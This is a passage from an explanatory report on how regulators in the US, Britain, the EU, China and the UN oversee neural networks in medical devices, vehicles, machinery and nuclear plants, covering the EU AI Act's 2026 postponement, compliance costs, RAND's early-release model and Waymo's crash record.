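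For example, the maker of a network that reads chest X-rays might plan to retrain it for a new brand of scanner. The plan could require the new version to find at least as many collapsed lungs as the old one on images from three hospitals that supplied no training data. If the new version failed this test, the maker could not release it under the plan. The maker would need a separate review to add tumour detection.

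The law on these plans covers all medical devices, but it suits neural networks particularly well. It lets the FDA hold developers to their own tests without needing a general standard for all networks. But a plan that reuses the same test images for every version risks data leakage. The FDA would need to look for this when it reviews the plan, because it will not review each update in advance. Plans are also optional, and most makers do not submit one.

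The FDA issued final guidance on change plans for AI in December 2024. In January 2025, it published a broader draft on the whole life of an AI device, including data, testing across patient groups and monitoring. Neither is binding, so a maker may use another method, but an FDA reviewer can still ask for missing evidence or refuse the application. A maker that sells a device without the required authorisation risks a warning letter, seizure of its products or a court order.

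British rules leave a larger gap in checks before sale. The Medical Devices Regulations 2002 let makers of devices in the lowest risk class, which includes some medical software, declare conformity themselves and register with the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). Independent approved bodies assess devices in the higher classes. The MHRA plans to move more software into those classes, which would subject more neural networks to independent assessment.

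Britain has moved faster on the duties makers have after a device is sold. Since June 2025, the law has set stricter rules for how makers monitor their devices and report serious incidents. The MHRA also runs the AI Airlock, a programme in which makers and regulators test how to assess AI devices. In September 2025, the MHRA set up a national commission to recommend a framework for AI in healthcare. The Airlock and the commission only help prepare for later requirements.

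### Road vehicles in the United States

American carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and NHTSA may later buy a car and test it. The National Academies committee contrasted NHTSA, which more often comes in near the end of development, with the FAA, which is usually involved early. No federal standard covers how well an automated system drives overall, so a carmaker can send a new driving network to customers as a software update without asking NHTSA first.

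If NHTSA finds a defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety, the maker has to recall the vehicles even if they meet every standard. This rule allowed NHTSA to act on Autopilot's weak checks on driver attention, although no standard specified what such checks should be.

NHTSA can also regulate a function without regulating the network behind it. In 2024, it issued a standard for automatic emergency braking in new cars, with an original deadline of September 2029. A car must avoid test vehicles and pedestrian dummies at set speeds, and the pedestrian tests are run in both daylight and darkness. It must not brake hard for harmless objects, such as a steel plate in the road. The standard covers both hazards that SMIRK's developers identified, missed pedestrians and ghost braking.

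Crash reporting is the most specific federal duty for automated driving. NHTSA's 2021 reporting order applies to makers and operators of vehicles with automated driving or driver assistance. NHTSA eased parts of the order in 2025, but companies must still report serious crashes within days. Those that don't comply risk civil penalties.

Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, was penalized over its reports of a crash in San Francisco in October 2023. Another car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise vehicle, which hit her, stopped and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. In 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty and accepted a $500,000 criminal fine for a false report. NHTSA only had to prove that Cruise had withheld required information, not that it had trained its network badly.

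Some states also require permission in advance, so the same network could need it in one state but not in another. California requires permits for testing and for driverless service, and it suspended Cruise's driverless permits within weeks of the crash. Arizona had no comparable permit when Uber was testing in Tempe.

### Road vehicles elsewhere

Many other countries, including Britain, Japan and the members of the European Union, use type approval, in which an authority checks a vehicle model before sale. United Nations regulations set common technical rules, and a country that applies one of these regulations accepts approvals granted under it by other countries. The United States does not take part in this system.

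UN Regulation 157 covers systems that drive a car within its lane on motorways. It sets measurable requirements for the whole car. If another vehicle cuts in, for example, the system must avoid a collision whenever the time to collision at that moment is greater than

v / (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds,

where v is the difference in speed in metres per second. The formula allows 0.35 seconds of delay and then braking at 6 metres per second squared. If the car is 10 metres per second faster than the vehicle cutting in, the limit is about 1.2 seconds, or a gap of 12 metres. An examiner can test this without opening the network. The regulation also requires an audit of the maker's safety management, because no set of track tests can cover all traffic.

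UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, covers driver assistance such as combined steering and speed control. The system must monitor whether the driver is engaged and give increasingly strong warnings if not, which addresses a weakness that investigators found in Autopilot. Makers must also monitor and report on the system's safety in use. A wider UN text on automated driving systems, which an expert group approved in January 2026, also calls for a safety case from the maker.

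Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle needs government authorisation before anyone may use it as self-driving. The safety principles that guide this decision must aim for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. An authorised company remains responsible for how the car drives, and the government can fine the company or suspend the authorisation. Companies and their senior managers can be prosecuted for withholding safety information. The government planned to have the full scheme working in the second half of 2027, so the Act has not yet had its full effect.

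China is moving from advice to compulsory national standards. In September 2025, its industry ministry published a draft standard for driver assistance systems, which are already in millions of cars. The draft is intended to apply to new models from 2027. It includes track and road tests and requires the car to check that the driver is paying attention. American law still has no equivalent standard.

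These rules define what the car must do, who is responsible for it and what the maker has to report. None of them depends on a settled method for training networks.

### Nuclear plants

A British nuclear site needs a licence from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). The licence conditions require the operator to produce a safety case and to control modifications according to their importance for safety, so an operator cannot add a neural network to a reactor's protection system without first justifying the change. For computer-based safety systems, ONR expects both evidence of careful production and independent checks of the finished product. The FAA and the draft aviation standard each emphasise only one of these.

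These duties are general, but ONR has published technical work on AI covering tolerance of failure, automatic and human supervision, and training data. ONR has also worked with HSE and the Environment Agency on a sandbox, a supervised setting in which regulators and companies explore how AI might meet existing requirements. If an operator breaks its licence conditions, ONR can stop an activity or prosecute.

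### Where a network can enter service unchecked

Regulators enforce some requirements in all these sectors, but a general duty is easier to evade if nobody checks compliance until after an accident. The largest gaps are in ordinary British workplaces and American cars. Requirements specific to machine learning appear mainly in approvals for individual products and in guidance, and many of the newer rules cover automated driving but don't mention the neural networks that make it possible.

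| Sector | Main duty | Does it name machine learning? | Can a network enter service with no prior check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| British workplaces | Reduce risk so far as is reasonably practicable | No | Yes, except at major hazard sites |
| Aircraft in the EU | Obtain approval | In special conditions; general rules only proposed | No |
| Aircraft in the US | Obtain approval | In issue papers for individual products | No |
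| Medical devices in the US | Obtain FDA authorisation and follow quality rules | In guidance | Only if the software is exempt or excluded |
| Medical devices in Britain | Show conformity and monitor after sale | In guidance | Yes, in the lowest risk class |
| Cars in the US | Certify own vehicles, recall defects, report crashes | No, but crash reporting names automated driving | Yes under federal law; some states require permits |
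| Cars under UN rules | Obtain type approval | No, but some rules name automated driving | No, for functions the rules cover |
| Self-driving cars in Britain | Obtain authorisation | No, but the Act names self-driving | No, once the full scheme is in force |
| Cars in China | Meet compulsory standards | No, but the draft names driver assistance | No, for functions the standards cover |
| British nuclear plants | Hold a licence and justify changes in a safety case | In technical publications | No, if the change matters for safety |

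## Why did the European Union postpone its rules?

The European Union decided to make good practice for safety-related AI compulsory, then postponed the duties before they took effect. Its AI Act has been in force since August 2024 and covers many industries. For "high-risk" systems, it turns most of the steps in AMLAS and the medical principles into legal duties. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act to delay the high-risk duties and stop them from applying directly to machinery.

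### The duties for high-risk systems

*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), from the law firm Osborne Clarke, is a working copy of the whole Act with the 2026 changes marked. Most duties for high-risk systems fall on the provider, the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name.

The provider must manage risks throughout the system's life and test the system against measures and thresholds chosen in advance. Training and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data must also suit the setting, so images from a bright, tidy warehouse might not be enough for a network that will work in a dark, crowded one. The system must log events automatically, and the provider must write documentation that lets an authority judge compliance. A person must be able to understand the system's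 limits, notice when they are relying on it too much, and override or stop it. The system's accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity must suit its purpose, and the instructions must state how accurate it is.

Providers must also have a quality management system, monitor their systems after sale, and report serious incidents. Fines for a large company can reach €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

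An engineer who had followed AMLAS would recognise nearly all of this. The Act goes further than AMLAS on incidents but is less specific about evidence. Neither sets a maximum failure rate.

According to the European Commission's help desk for the Act, an AI system in a product is high-risk if it meets two conditions. It must be a safety component of a product covered by one of the listed European product laws, or be such a product itself. That law must also require an independent body to assess the product.

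Legislators used the Omnibus to redefine "safety component". The term now covers any component that is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or whose failure would endanger people or property. It excludes systems used only for non-safety aspects of convenience, efficiency or quality control. A network that plans a forklift's shortest route would normally be excluded, but one that triggers its emergency brake would be covered. The braking network would still be covered if its maker described it as driver assistance, because its failure would endanger people.

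The AI Act's technical requirements do not apply directly to cars, trains and aircraft, but the Commission has to take those requirements into account when it writes new rules for each sector. EASA's proposal of November 2025 is an example.

### What the amendment changed

The high-risk duties were originally due to start in August 2026 for a list of sensitive uses, including safety components in critical infrastructure, and in August 2027 for safety components in products. The Omnibus postponed them by 16 months for the sensitive uses and by a year for products. The new dates apply whether or not the standards are finished.

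| Date | What is due |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation starts to apply |
| 2 August 2027 | The Commission must have specified which AI Act duties it will limit where product law already gives equal protection |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties start for sensitive uses, such as critical infrastructure |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties start for products such as medical devices, and matching rules for machinery must apply |

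The delay will affect some products beyond these dates. A maker that lawfully sells one unit of a model before the duties start may keep selling that model without meeting them, as long as the design does not change significantly. The original Act already had this kind of exemption, and the Omnibus made clear that it covers every unit of the same model. A medical network that reaches the market in July 2028 could therefore stay on sale for years without meeting the AI Act's requirements. Its maker would also have a reason not to redesign it, even if a new design would be safer.

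Legislators moved machinery into the group that already contained cars and aircraft. The Commission must now add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are binding rules it adopts under powers granted by a law. These acts must reflect the AI Act's technical requirements and its duties on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and serious incidents.

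This change seems to have come late. The title of the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) names the AI Act and the aviation law but not the Machinery Regulation, which appears in the final law's title. According to IAPP's *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules*, the overlap with industrial laws was a main focus of the overnight talks that produced the deal in May 2026.

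Medical devices stayed under the AI Act. From August 2028, the assessment that a device already needs under medical device law will also cover the AI requirements, so the maker will not need a separate procedure. The Commission may limit individual AI Act duties for medical devices, but only where device law protects people at least as well. The same is true of lifts, protective equipment and the other products to which the Act applies directly.

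### What machine makers must do from January 2027

Machinery makers will have to follow some AI rules before 2028. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces a directive from 2006. Legislators adopted it a year before the AI Act, and it already mentions machine learning.

An independent body must assess six categories of product under this law, according to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*. Two of the six cover "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", one in safety components and the other in safety systems built into machines. The federation of industrial unions, industriAll Europe, complains that negotiators cut the number of categories needing independent assessment from 25 to six. The two machine learning categories kept that requirement,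 and the final law lists another 19 categories under less strict procedures, for a total of 25.

For machines with self-evolving behaviour, the Machinery Regulation adds several duties:

- The maker's risk assessment must cover hazards that could arise as the behaviour changes in foreseeable ways.
- The machine must not act outside its defined task and space.
- The machine must not change its own settings, even while learning, if the change could create a danger.
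- The machine must record data about its safety-related decisions, and those data must remain available for a year.
- It must be possible to correct the machine at all times.

The law also has a general rule that errors in a control system's logic must not lead to hazardous situations. No maker can promise that a vision network will never miss a person, so a maker who relies on one will usually need other protection too. If the state of the art does not allow a maker to meet an objective fully, the maker must come as close as possible. Legislators therefore imposed the duty before perfect methods existed.

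It is unclear which networks count as self-evolving. Most networks in current products stop learning before they are sold. The testing company Intertek (2025) thinks the term still covers them, because their behaviour comes from training rather than explicit programming. This reading is not official, and Intertek sells assessments, so it would gain from a broad definition. The law refers to a "learning phase" and to the "intended evolution" of behaviour, which better describe a network that continues to learn than one with fixed weights.

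On a narrow reading of the rules, a network with fixed weights could avoid compulsory independent assessment. It might still fall into the category for devices that detect people, and makers of those devices can assess their own products only if they fully apply suitable harmonised standards. Member states set the penalties, which may include criminal penalties for serious breaches, and authorities can order a recall.

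### The reasons given for the delay

The official explanation begins with delays to the harmonised standards that providers were expected to follow. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC in May 2023 to write standards for high-risk systems by April 2025. They missed that deadline and then a second one, in August 2025. The first harmonised standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, when the others were still in development.

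Legislators also blamed member states. They wrote in the preamble to the Omnibus that national authorities and arrangements for assessing products were also late, and that the combined delays had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

Industry put more weight on duplicate rules. An AI system that stops a machine when someone comes near could have fallen under both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026), a statement from a trade association for technology companies, welcomed the end of "double conformity assessment" for machine makers. It said the change would save a typical smaller company up to €600,000 in the first year. The association had led more than 50 industry groups in a letter asking for the change. It objected that makers of medical devices still faced overlapping duties.

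The argument that the AI Act duplicated product laws is weaker than this suggests. The Act already required makers of these products to follow the assessment procedure in their own product law and to include the AI requirements in it. It also let them add AI risks to their existing risk and quality management systems. The preamble to the Omnibus says the AI Act complements product laws "without duplicating them", yet a few paragraphs later it justifies the change for machinery on the grounds that the AI Act and the machinery law might overlap.

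Duplication could still have arisen. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from a French occupational risk body, gives the example of a manufacturer that has its AI component assessed under one law and the complete machine under the other. Intertek's *The EU omnibus carve out* mentions possible duplicate documents and multiple assessments, but adds that the change does not remove the work. Before the deal, industriAll Europe asked for evidence that the original arrangement disproportionately burdened machine makers. Neither the preamble nor DIGITALEUROPE's statement documents a case of a maker having to pay for the same assessment twice. Such a case would be hard to find because the duties had not yet started.

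Competitiveness was the third reason. DIGITALEUROPE argued that Europe receives less than 10% of global investment in AI and that its best opportunity is in industrial products. Its director general summed up the deal as "Draghi 1, Red Tape 0", referring to Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister who wrote a report on Europe's economy. The Omnibus was more than a response to late standards. Missing standards justify waiting until they are ready, but duplication and competitiveness explain why machinery had to move to a different law.

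### Was compliance impossible or only costly?

Complying with most of the duties without harmonised standards was costly but possible, because those standards are voluntary. SMIRK's developers documented their hazards, data and tests without any harmonised standard to follow. Legislators cited a heavier burden and a significant increase in costs that did not justify keeping the original date, but they did not say that compliance was impossible.

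The extra cost is still a reasonable concern. Without a standard, a provider has to guess how representative its data must be and how accurate its network must be. Suppose a forklift's network detects 97% of the people in a warehouse. One country's authority might accept that figure because the forklift has a second sensor, while another's might reject it. A large company can pay for extra tests and legal advice to reduce the risk of rejection, but a small one may decide not to sell the product.

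Without the standards, some makers would also lose the option of assessing their own products. Some product laws allow this if the maker follows harmonised standards. Under the Omnibus, the maker of a high-risk product can do so only if it has applied harmonised standards, or common specifications written by the Commission, that cover all the AI requirements. With only the standard on quality management finished, an independent body would have to assess the product.

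If no such body is ready, the maker cannot sell the product lawfully, however well its engineers built the network. The shortage of assessors is therefore a stronger reason for delay than the missing standards. The Omnibus partly addresses the shortage by letting bodies that already assess products such as medical devices also check the AI requirements for a limited time, provided that authorities have examined their competence. These bodies must apply for full approval by 28 January 2028. This could have eased some of the shortage without a delay to every duty, although a body that checks pacemakers well may have few people who understand training data.

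The Commission also had an alternative to waiting for CEN and CENELEC, because the AI Act lets it adopt common specifications when the standards bodies miss a deadline. Legislators listed the delay in common specifications among the reasons for postponement, so the Commission partly controlled one cause of the postponement. Writing specifications quickly would have been risky, because the Commission would have needed the same scarce experts as the standards bodies.

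Legislators could have been more selective about what they postponed. Providers can keep test data separate, log events and report serious incidents without waiting for a standard. They have more reason to wait for a standard on accuracy, because the Act specifies no numerical level. But legislators postponed the technical requirements as a group. Even the duty to have a quality management system will not start until December 2027 at the earliest, more than a year after the standard for it appeared.

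The Machinery Regulation takes the opposite approach to missing standards. If a category of machinery poses a serious risk, a lack of harmonised standards is one of the grounds for requiring independent assessment, as is uncertainty about how to assess the risks of a new technology. This makes sense where competent assessors exist, because someone outside the company then has to judge the evidence that a standard would otherwise have defined. It would have been harder to apply this approach to the AI Act in 2026, when the assessors were not ready either.

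### A forklift that fails to brake

Trade unions opposed the Omnibus from the start. In November 2025, *Commission must respect EU rule-making rather than bowing to Silicon Valley*, from the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), accused the Commission of giving in to American pressure. After the deal in May, ETUC argued that removing machinery was unnecessary because the AI Act already prevented duplication (statement carried by its Estonian member EAKL, *AI Omnibus deal weakens worker safety protections*, 2026). The preamble to the Omnibus supports the unions on that point.

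Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, made the confederation's case with an imaginary accident. A forklift has an AI system that detects people and applies the emergency brake. When a worker steps out from behind some boxes, the system fails to recognise the person, but the driver stops just in time. Afterwards, neither the driver nor the safety representative can find out whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault, because there is no usable record.

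Ståhl and Romani conclude that workers and manufacturers will face uncertainty until August 2028. They write that the AI Act imposes binding duties in areas such as data and quality management, while the Machinery Regulation has no equivalent AI-specific duties. Manufacturers may rely on standards written for the AI Act in the meantime, but Ståhl and Romani object that a standard cannot create a protection that the law does not guarantee.

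They are right about standards, but the Machinery Regulation requires more than they suggest. The table compares the AI Act's duties with those that will apply from January 2027 to machines with self-evolving behaviour.

| Subject | AI Act, once its duties start | Machinery Regulation, from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Managed throughout the system's life | Assessed by the maker, including foreseeable changes in behaviour |
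| Training data | Relevant, representative and as free of errors as possible | No specific requirement |
| Records | Automatic logs | Data on safety-related decisions, available for a year |
| Human control | A person can understand, override and stop the system | Correction possible at all times, and an emergency stop on most machines |
| Accuracy | An appropriate level, stated in the instructions | No stated level, but errors in control logic must not create hazards |

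The clearest gap concerns training data. A forklift network might miss a worker because its training data included no pictures of people partly hidden by boxes. Under the Machinery Regulation, an assessor could still ask about those pictures, since the maker must show that errors will not create a danger. EUROGIP points out that the general safety requirements remain fully applicable. But the law would not explicitly require the maker to check for such gaps, and a maker that assessed its own product might never do so. The European Commission's public page on the law, *AI Act*, describes existing legislation as "insufficient to address the specific challenges AI systems may bring".

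The forklift's missing record is a more complicated problem. If its braking system counts as self-evolving, the Machinery Regulation will require data on its decisions, but only to show that the machine complies to an authority that has made a reasoned request. The driver and the safety representative would have no right to see the data. The AI Act would not have solved this either, because it requires companies to keep logs but gives workers no general right to inspect them.

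If the forklift's network has fixed weights and does not count as self-evolving, the example may not support the unions' argument. An ordinary forklift is not on the list of machines that need independent assessment, and without that requirement its braking system would not have been high-risk under the original AI Act. The argument therefore depends on the same broad reading of "self-evolving" that Intertek favours. The Commission could remove much of this doubt by stating whether networks with fixed weights are covered.

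Another loss, which has received less attention, concerns the AI Act's duties for companies that use high-risk systems. Employers must assign competent people to oversee such a system and tell workers and their representatives before introducing one. These duties no longer apply to AI safety components in machinery, and they are not among those the Commission must carry over. The Machinery Regulation deals with companies that make and sell machines, so these duties would fit awkwardly there. European law on health and safety at work gives employers general duties, but none specific to AI.

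*The AI Omnibus*, by AlgorithmWatch, a group that campaigns on automated decisions, argues that machinery law was not designed for the full range of AI risks, including effects on the pace of work and the monitoring of workers. The AI Act separately classes tools for managing workers as high-risk, so it would probably still cover a system that assigns tasks to drivers. A system that slows the forklift near people is more likely to come under machinery law alone.

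The Omnibus withdrew no protection that workers already had, because the AI Act's duties would not have reached forklifts before August 2027. If the Commission meets its deadline, workers will get the matching protection a year later than originally planned. They would have waited just as long if machinery had stayed under the AI Act, because the Omnibus postponed the duties for all products.

The AI Act's duties for medical devices will start on 2 August 2028 without any further decision, but the Commission must first write the requirements for machinery in delegated acts, which the Parliament or the Council can block. The Omnibus sets a deadline for these acts but no rules that apply if it is missed, so a delay would leave machine makers with no legal duty to check their training data. A clause applying the AI Act's own requirements until the delegated acts were ready would have prevented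 this.

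## What would be lost by enforcing too early?

Some objections to enforcement would apply even if Europe's standards and assessors had been ready on time. A law can keep requiring a method after engineers have found a better one, burden small companies most, and make people trust a product too much. It can also block a system that would have injured fewer people than the humans it would have replaced.

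### Methods that outlive their reasons

American regulators wrote their vehicle standards on the assumption that a car would have a human driver. RAND explains that the standards require a steering wheel, mirrors and pedals, which made sense under that assumption but which a driverless car does not need. In 2015, Google's self-driving car division, which later became Waymo, had to ask NHTSA how to certify its designs.

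Rules about neural networks could become outdated quickly. Paven's 1996 advice to train a network from several random starting points was easy to follow when networks were small. If Parliament had made it law, a company might now have to train a network with billions of weights several times, at great expense and probably for little gain in safety. Legislators also revise rules slowly. Even aviation's guidance on electronic hardware, which is not a law, will be 28 years old when its revision appears.

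Requiring a technique also leads engineers to spend effort on it that they could spend on a better one. If a law had required the kind of run-time monitor SMIRK uses, SMIRK's developers would have had less reason to replace a monitor that rejected construction workers.

The objection is much weaker against rules that do not name a technique. Keeping test data separate, for example, has remained sound advice since the 1990s.

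### What compliance costs

In its 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act, the European Commission estimated that an average high-risk system costing about €170,000 would need another €6,000 to €7,000 to comply, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. The total is 5% to 9% of the system's cost, which few companies would find ruinous.

But a company without a quality management system would also have to create one. A study for the Commission estimated the cost at €193,000 to €330,000, plus about €71,000 a year for maintenance. A company with 20 AI systems could spread the initial cost over all of them, at roughly €10,000 to €17,000 each. A start-up with one system would pay more for its quality management than for its product. A small firm developed the intensive care alarm monitor of the 1990s, and a fixed cost of this size might have prevented it from doing so.

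These figures are forecasts, and many makers of medical devices already have a suitable quality system. Measurements of regulation's effect on a market are rarer. Antonissen and colleagues found that the number of new European radiology products fell from 44 in 2020 to four in 2022. The fall followed stricter device rules, though a saturated market may also have contributed. How much patients lost depends on whether the missing products would have worked, and most products already on sale in 2020 had no peer-reviewed paper.

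### Trust in a certificate

A certificate applies to the version an assessor examined, and companies update driving software often. Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, quotes Philip Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, who thinks companies should "reset the odometer" on their safety records after a major update. In December 2025, Waymo issued a recall because its cars had repeatedly driven past stopped school buses. Missy Cummings, a robotics researcher at George Mason University, suggested that a flawed update could be responsible. If she is right, a certificate for the earlier version would have reassured parents even though it did not cover the update that put their children at risk.

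People may also take fewer precautions around a product they believe is safe. Henry Liu, an engineering professor at the University of Michigan, suspects that robotaxi passengers don't wear seat belts because they assume they will be fine. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) found at least one unbelted person in five of the 33 occupied Waymo cars whose crashes it analysed. It has no comparable figure for ordinary taxis, so Liu's suspicion remains a guess.

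Products without a certificate can also inspire too much trust, which was NHTSA's complaint about the name "Autopilot". A certificate that lists the software version, the operating domain and the failure rate that tests can support would give buyers better information than an advertisement, though one marked only "approved" might not.

### RAND's case for early release

Delay can kill people just as a bad product can. In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, the head of the Governors Highway Safety Association, which represents American state road safety offices, objects that people have expected automated vehicles to be flawless while quietly accepting the deaths that human drivers cause.

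To estimate the cost of waiting, Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, compared road deaths in a future with automated cars and a future without them. In simplified form, the number of deaths in a year is

D = M × [(1 − s) × h + s × a],

where M is the total distance driven, s is the share driven by automated cars, h is the death rate per mile for human drivers and a is the rate for automated cars. The user of the model chooses how quickly automated cars spread, how safe they are at first and later, and whether owners can upgrade old ones. The user also chooses how much people drive and how much safer ordinary cars become.

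More than 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016. If automated cars had driven 10% of the miles and been 10% safer than human drivers, they would have prevented about 370 of those deaths. If they had driven 80% of the miles and been 90% safer, they would have prevented almost 27,000. Nearly all the benefit of early release therefore comes later, when the cars have improved and become common.

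RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) works through two of the scenarios.

| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at release | 10% better than the average driver | Nearly perfect |
| Later improvement | About 90% better by 2035 | Little left to gain |
| Time to reach 80% of all miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

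Releasing self-driving cars late saves fewer lives because people take decades to replace their cars. Kalra and Groves ran 500 scenarios, and early release saved more lives in the long term in all of them and in the short term in most. According to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*, they also tried waiting until the cars were 75% better than human drivers, and early release still saved more lives.

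The model does not predict any of its inputs. Kalra also warned that a public backlash after a crash could halt the industry, and thought the right moment for release was probably somewhere between the two thresholds. RAND disclosed that her spouse was president of a company that develops automated vehicles, and said that neither he nor his employers had influenced the work.

Kalra and Groves's result depends heavily on two assumptions. One is that the regulator knows how safe the cars are. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (Koopman and Wagner, 2020) points out that Kalra and Groves treated safety at release as perfectly known. If cars that seem 10% safer are really 10% more dangerous, a fleet expected to prevent 370 deaths a year would instead cause 370 additional deaths. RAND conceded that there was no accepted way to tell when a car had passed the threshold.

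The other assumption is that cars improve much faster once many people use them. Waiting does about as well only if cars can improve quickly without widespread use, which seemed implausible in 2017. Waymo has since provided some evidence on whether they can.

### Waymo's crash record

By June 2026, Waymo's robotaxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five American urban areas. Waymo compares their crashes on ordinary streets with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places.

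| Outcome of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The counts follow from Waymo's published reductions. The intervals, calculated here from those counts, account for chance variation in Waymo's crashes but not errors in the human benchmark.

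The reduction depends on the type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where human drivers would have had 404. They had 7 with pedestrians instead of 93, and 9 with cyclists instead of 65. Rear-end crashes were only 48% lower, at 88 instead of 169. A robotaxi can avoid hitting the car in front, but it has less control over whether the driver behind hits it.

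Waymo's own researchers developed this method and published it in peer-reviewed papers. Teoh and two colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which car insurers fund, made a separate comparison. They read the crash reports that companies must send to NHTSA and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. Only 22% of the crashes qualified, even counting the doubtful ones. They then compared Waymo's driverless crashes from 2021 to 2024, over about 50 million miles, with police-reported crashes in the same urban areas.

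| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo's rate divided by the human rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 0.32 | 0.25 to 0.40 |
| With a nonfatal injury | 14 | 0.19 | 0.11 to 0.32 |
| Side impact or angle | 23 | 0.39 | 0.26 to 0.59 |
| Waymo hit the car in front | 2 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.37 |
| The car behind hit Waymo | 13 | 0.60 | 0.35 to 1.03 |
| With a pedestrian | 1 | 0.24 | 0.03 to 1.69 |
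| With a cyclist | 3 | 1.19 | 0.38 to 3.69 |

When an interval includes 1, we can't tell whether Waymo does better than people. The IIHS data therefore support a large overall reduction but neither confirm nor refute Waymo's figures for pedestrians and cyclists. The study is also less independent than it looks, because the mileage and crash descriptions come from Waymo.

The estimated reduction in injury crashes depends more on the choice of benchmark than on chance. For San Francisco, Waymo assumes that human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues at the IIHS use 1.27. Waymo raises the police figures to allow for unreported crashes and gives more weight to the busy districts where its cars drive. The IIHS team did neither and averaged over the wider urban area. Comparing Waymo's overall injury crash rate of 0.67 with the IIHS benchmark for all cities,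 1.49, lowers the reduction from 82% to 55%. This comparison understates the reduction because Waymo's count includes slight injuries that people would not report to the police, but it still shows a substantial benefit.

Other methods support the same conclusion. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study that the insurer Swiss Re carried out with Waymo, using claims from 25.3 million miles of driving. Waymo's injury claims were 92% lower than those for all human-driven cars and 90% lower than those for recent models, so newer safety equipment does not explain most of the difference. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types, which requires no mileage data, and finds a pattern consistent with Waymo's.

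### What the critics dispute

Zipper interviewed researchers who were not convinced. Liu objected that Waymo's cars had mostly driven on streets with limits of 35 mph or less. Both comparisons exclude motorways, which answers part of the objection, but neither matches the speed limits of the remaining roads. Koopman noted that Waymo's cars carry no passengers for about half of their mileage in California, so fewer people can be hurt. The IIHS team confirmed that this lowers the injury rate, but the lack of passengers cannot explain the fall in airbag deployments, since airbags go off in empty cars too.

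Cummings wants to know how often remote staff help the cars. Waymo says an outside audit found that its remote assistance follows industry practice. If the staff prevent crashes, the safety record depends on them as well as the cars, and a company that copied only the cars might have a worse record.

Waymo's case is weakest on deaths. Its cars had been in two fatal crashes by about 127 million miles, though they weren't directly responsible for either. Matthew Raifman of the University of California, Berkeley, divides the miles by the deaths and gets a worse rate than the American average of about one death per 80 million miles. Two crashes are too few to support that conclusion, since they are compatible with a true rate anywhere from one per 18 million miles to one per 525 million. The comparison is also unfair to Waymo because one of the crashes involved seven vehicles. National statistics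 would count that death against the miles driven by all seven, but Raifman counts it against Waymo's miles alone.

Waymo accepts that it has not driven far enough to compare deaths. Koopman told The New Republic, for *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths*, that Waymo would need a billion miles, and Zipper reports that Koopman has also estimated two billion.

The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers*, a reply to Zipper, calls the evidence for Waymo overwhelming. For injuries on the streets where Waymo operates, that is closer to the truth than Zipper's headline. The evidence does not extend to other companies, because only Waymo publishes enough mileage for such studies. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles’ blind spot* (2026) reports that inconsistent data leave no common measure. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) makes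 the suitably narrow claim that Waymo's cars are safer "on a limited scale".

More driving could cancel some of robotaxis' safety benefit. With 82% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, robotaxis would have to drive more than five miles for each human-driven mile they replace before injury crashes increased. But a robotaxi trip that replaces a bus ride or a walk may not replace any car travel.

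By Waymo's figures, each million miles driven by a robotaxi instead of a person prevents about 0.2 crashes with serious injury or death. At that rate, a rule that left 50 million of those miles to human drivers would lead to about ten more such crashes.

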